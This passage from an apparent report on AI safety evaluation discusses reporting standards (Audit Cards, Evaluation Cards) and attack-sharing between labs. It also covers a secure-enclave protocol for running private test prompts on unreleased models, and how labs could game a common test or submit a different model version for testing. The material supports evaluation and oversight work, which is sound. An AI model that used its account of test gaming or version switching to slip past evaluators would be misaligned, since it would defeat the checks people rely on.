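Labs will keep running their own tests, so several groups have proposed standards for describing them. STREAM, from August 2025, sets out what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and includes a three-page template. *Audit Cards*, from the same year, covers who the evaluators are, what they examined, their methods, their access, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the result. For METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI, readers could fill in the access part of an audit card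 but couldn't find out what OpenAI had redacted.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes the broadest format and applies it to about 102,000 published results. It replaces the usual combination of model, test and score with a path of up to five levels. For example, the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" shows that this is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Readers can therefore see when two results with the same label come from different parts of a test.

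Each card then shows whether important settings are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether other reports agree. Applying the format to GPT-5.6 Sol's gore score of 0.708, discussed earlier, reveals several gaps.

| Item | What OpenAI's system card provides |
|---|---|
| Path | Production Benchmarks, gore, share of acceptable replies |
| Source of the prompts | Cases that OpenAI's earlier models handled badly |
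| Number of prompts | Missing |
| Replies per prompt | Missing |
| Description of the graders | Missing |
| Margin of error | Missing |
| Access to the prompts | None |
| Who reported it | OpenAI alone |

The number of prompts would be the most useful addition because it would let readers judge whether Sol's decline from GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. OpenAI could easily publish it without revealing any prompts. Describing the graders would take more work, and measuring their error rates would take even more, because someone would have to check a sample by hand.

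Gaps like these are normal. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's replies are. When a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. Results came from only one party for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

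These figures cover AI tests in general, including mathematics and programming, so they may not describe safety tests accurately. The format also omits pilot runs and commitments made before testing, which matter a great deal for red-team data. Reuel and colleagues leave these to other systems and include only items likely to appear in published documents. OpenAI could fill in every line for the gore score without disclosing how many prompts it had tried and discarded.

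Like an audit, a perfectly completed card can show readers why two labs' scores aren't comparable, but it can't make them comparable.

### Sharing attacks between labs

Labs can also share private data with each other. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If Lab B finds a new way to extract weapons advice from a model, it can warn Lab A without making the method public.

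Sharing attacks between labs is valuable for safety, but once a lab trains on a shared attack, that attack is no longer a useful test of its model. Two labs' models may therefore become safer without becoming easier to compare. The labs could hold back a random sample of attacks for a trusted outsider to run on both models, but each lab would then have to leave its rival exposed to those attacks until the test was over. If an attack is really dangerous, warning the rival immediately is the better choice.

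### Running a private test on a private model

Outside evaluators usually can't keep their prompts secret from the developer of a closed model, because the model runs on the developer's servers, which receive every prompt. Bucknall and colleagues say this was part of the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully hidden one. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the same exposure when they tested each other's models in 2025.

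Bucknall and colleagues call this a *mutual privacy problem*. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let $P_E$ and $R_M$ be the same things with the roles reversed. The problem arises when both of these overlaps contain something:

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

The evaluator may need to know exactly which version of a model it tested, which the lab would rather not reveal. The lab may want to see the prompts, which the evaluator wants to keep private so it can use them on the next model. A confidentiality agreement can make misuse less likely, but the lab would still have the prompts.

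One technical solution is a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, include enclaves among the safeguards they recommend for remote evaluations. Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret prompts and Lab A has an unreleased model. The test could run as follows:

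1. Both sides agree on a program that loads the model, gives it the prompts, judges the replies and releases only a failure rate. Each side inspects the code.
2. The program starts inside the enclave. The chip produces a signed statement with a *hash* of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. Each side checks this hash against the code it approved. If they match, Lab A sends its encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted prompts, with keys that only the enclave can use.
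4. The program runs the test and releases the failure rate, along with hashes of the model and the prompt set. It then erases everything else.
5. When Lab A releases its model, an inspector compares the hash of the released version with the one from the test.

If the prompts in Lab B's test have the same hash, readers know that both labs were tested on the same set. The last step addresses another worry raised by Bucknall and colleagues, that a company could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. The model's hash identifies the version without disclosing how the model works.

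The enclave seems to add little computing time. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chips was below 7% for most language-model queries. The engineering probably costs far more than the extra computing, because Lab A would have to make a very large model run in the enclave and both sides would have to pay people to check the code. Methods that compute directly on encrypted data don't rely on protected hardware, but they are currently much too slow for models of this size.

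Both sides still have to trust the company that made the chip, because a flaw in the hardware could expose the model or the prompts. They also have to trust whoever inspected the program, because a badly written one might release results one prompt at a time, which would let Lab A learn a lot about the test.

The evaluator also has to trust the judge. If the program erases the replies, nobody can check them for the kind of grading errors that OpenAI found by reading Claude's replies. The evaluator could keep a sample, but some replies might contain details that Lab A doesn't want to hand over. As a compromise, one person from each side could read a random sample on a supervised computer before the program erases the rest.

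Lab A can't easily tell whether the prompts are fair, either. A rival could pay for a test that targets the model's known weaknesses, and the result would look as official as any other. An independent expert would therefore have to read the prompts first and report on how the evaluator chose them. An enclave also suits a fixed set of prompts much better than a human attacker, who needs to read each reply before deciding what to try next. An automated attacker could adapt inside the enclave if both sides agreed on it in advance. If Lab A loads only its model, the result won't reflect the filters that protect its customers.

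### The danger of a single common test

A reasonable objection to common tests is that every lab would train for the same narrow target. Bucknall and colleagues quote an earlier warning that publishing a metric encourages developers to build models that "simply meet the metrics". This would be worse than one lab neglecting a risk, because all the models might share the same blind spot, and an attacker who found it could use the same method on every product. Attacks already transfer between models at rates of 15% to 50%, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025).

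Hiding the prompts only reduces the problem, because labs would still know the categories and roughly how the test works, and they could learn from each score. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes Model Risk Bench, a public set of tools that finds a model's weaknesses, offers further training to fix them and measures the effect. Artificial Analysis's safety index includes the same risk definitions. A developer that used these tools would get a better score and perhaps a safer model, but the score alone couldn't show how much safer the model was.

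Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". That could work even if labs train their models for its tests, since a model that learns to ignore hidden instructions in emails is more useful to a bank. But a lab that moves staff from an untested risk to a tested one may improve its ranking while its product becomes more dangerous for some customers.

Common and private tests can be used together. Labs can use their own attacks to find and fix new failures, while outsiders run a common test to compare models. Comparing the results can also show whether an improvement is specific to one test. If the success rate of attacks on Lab A's model falls from 10% to 2% on the common test, but only from 10% to 9% on private attacks that the lab kept out of training, most of the improvement is specific to the common test. Lab A has little reason to publish the private result voluntarily, so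 an embedded evaluator would be useful.

An outside tester can also change part of the common test regularly, which makes it harder for labs to prepare for. If the tester replaces a third of the hidden prompts each year, the other two thirds still link one year's scores to the next. The tester can then publish the retired prompts so that the public can judge their quality and see what the old scores measured.

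This takes money that many testers don't have. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of releases and soaring computing costs are straining outside evaluators. Evaluators who can't run every test on every model could run a small common test on all of them and save the expensive expert attacks for the models that do best on it, since an easy test can't tell those models apart.
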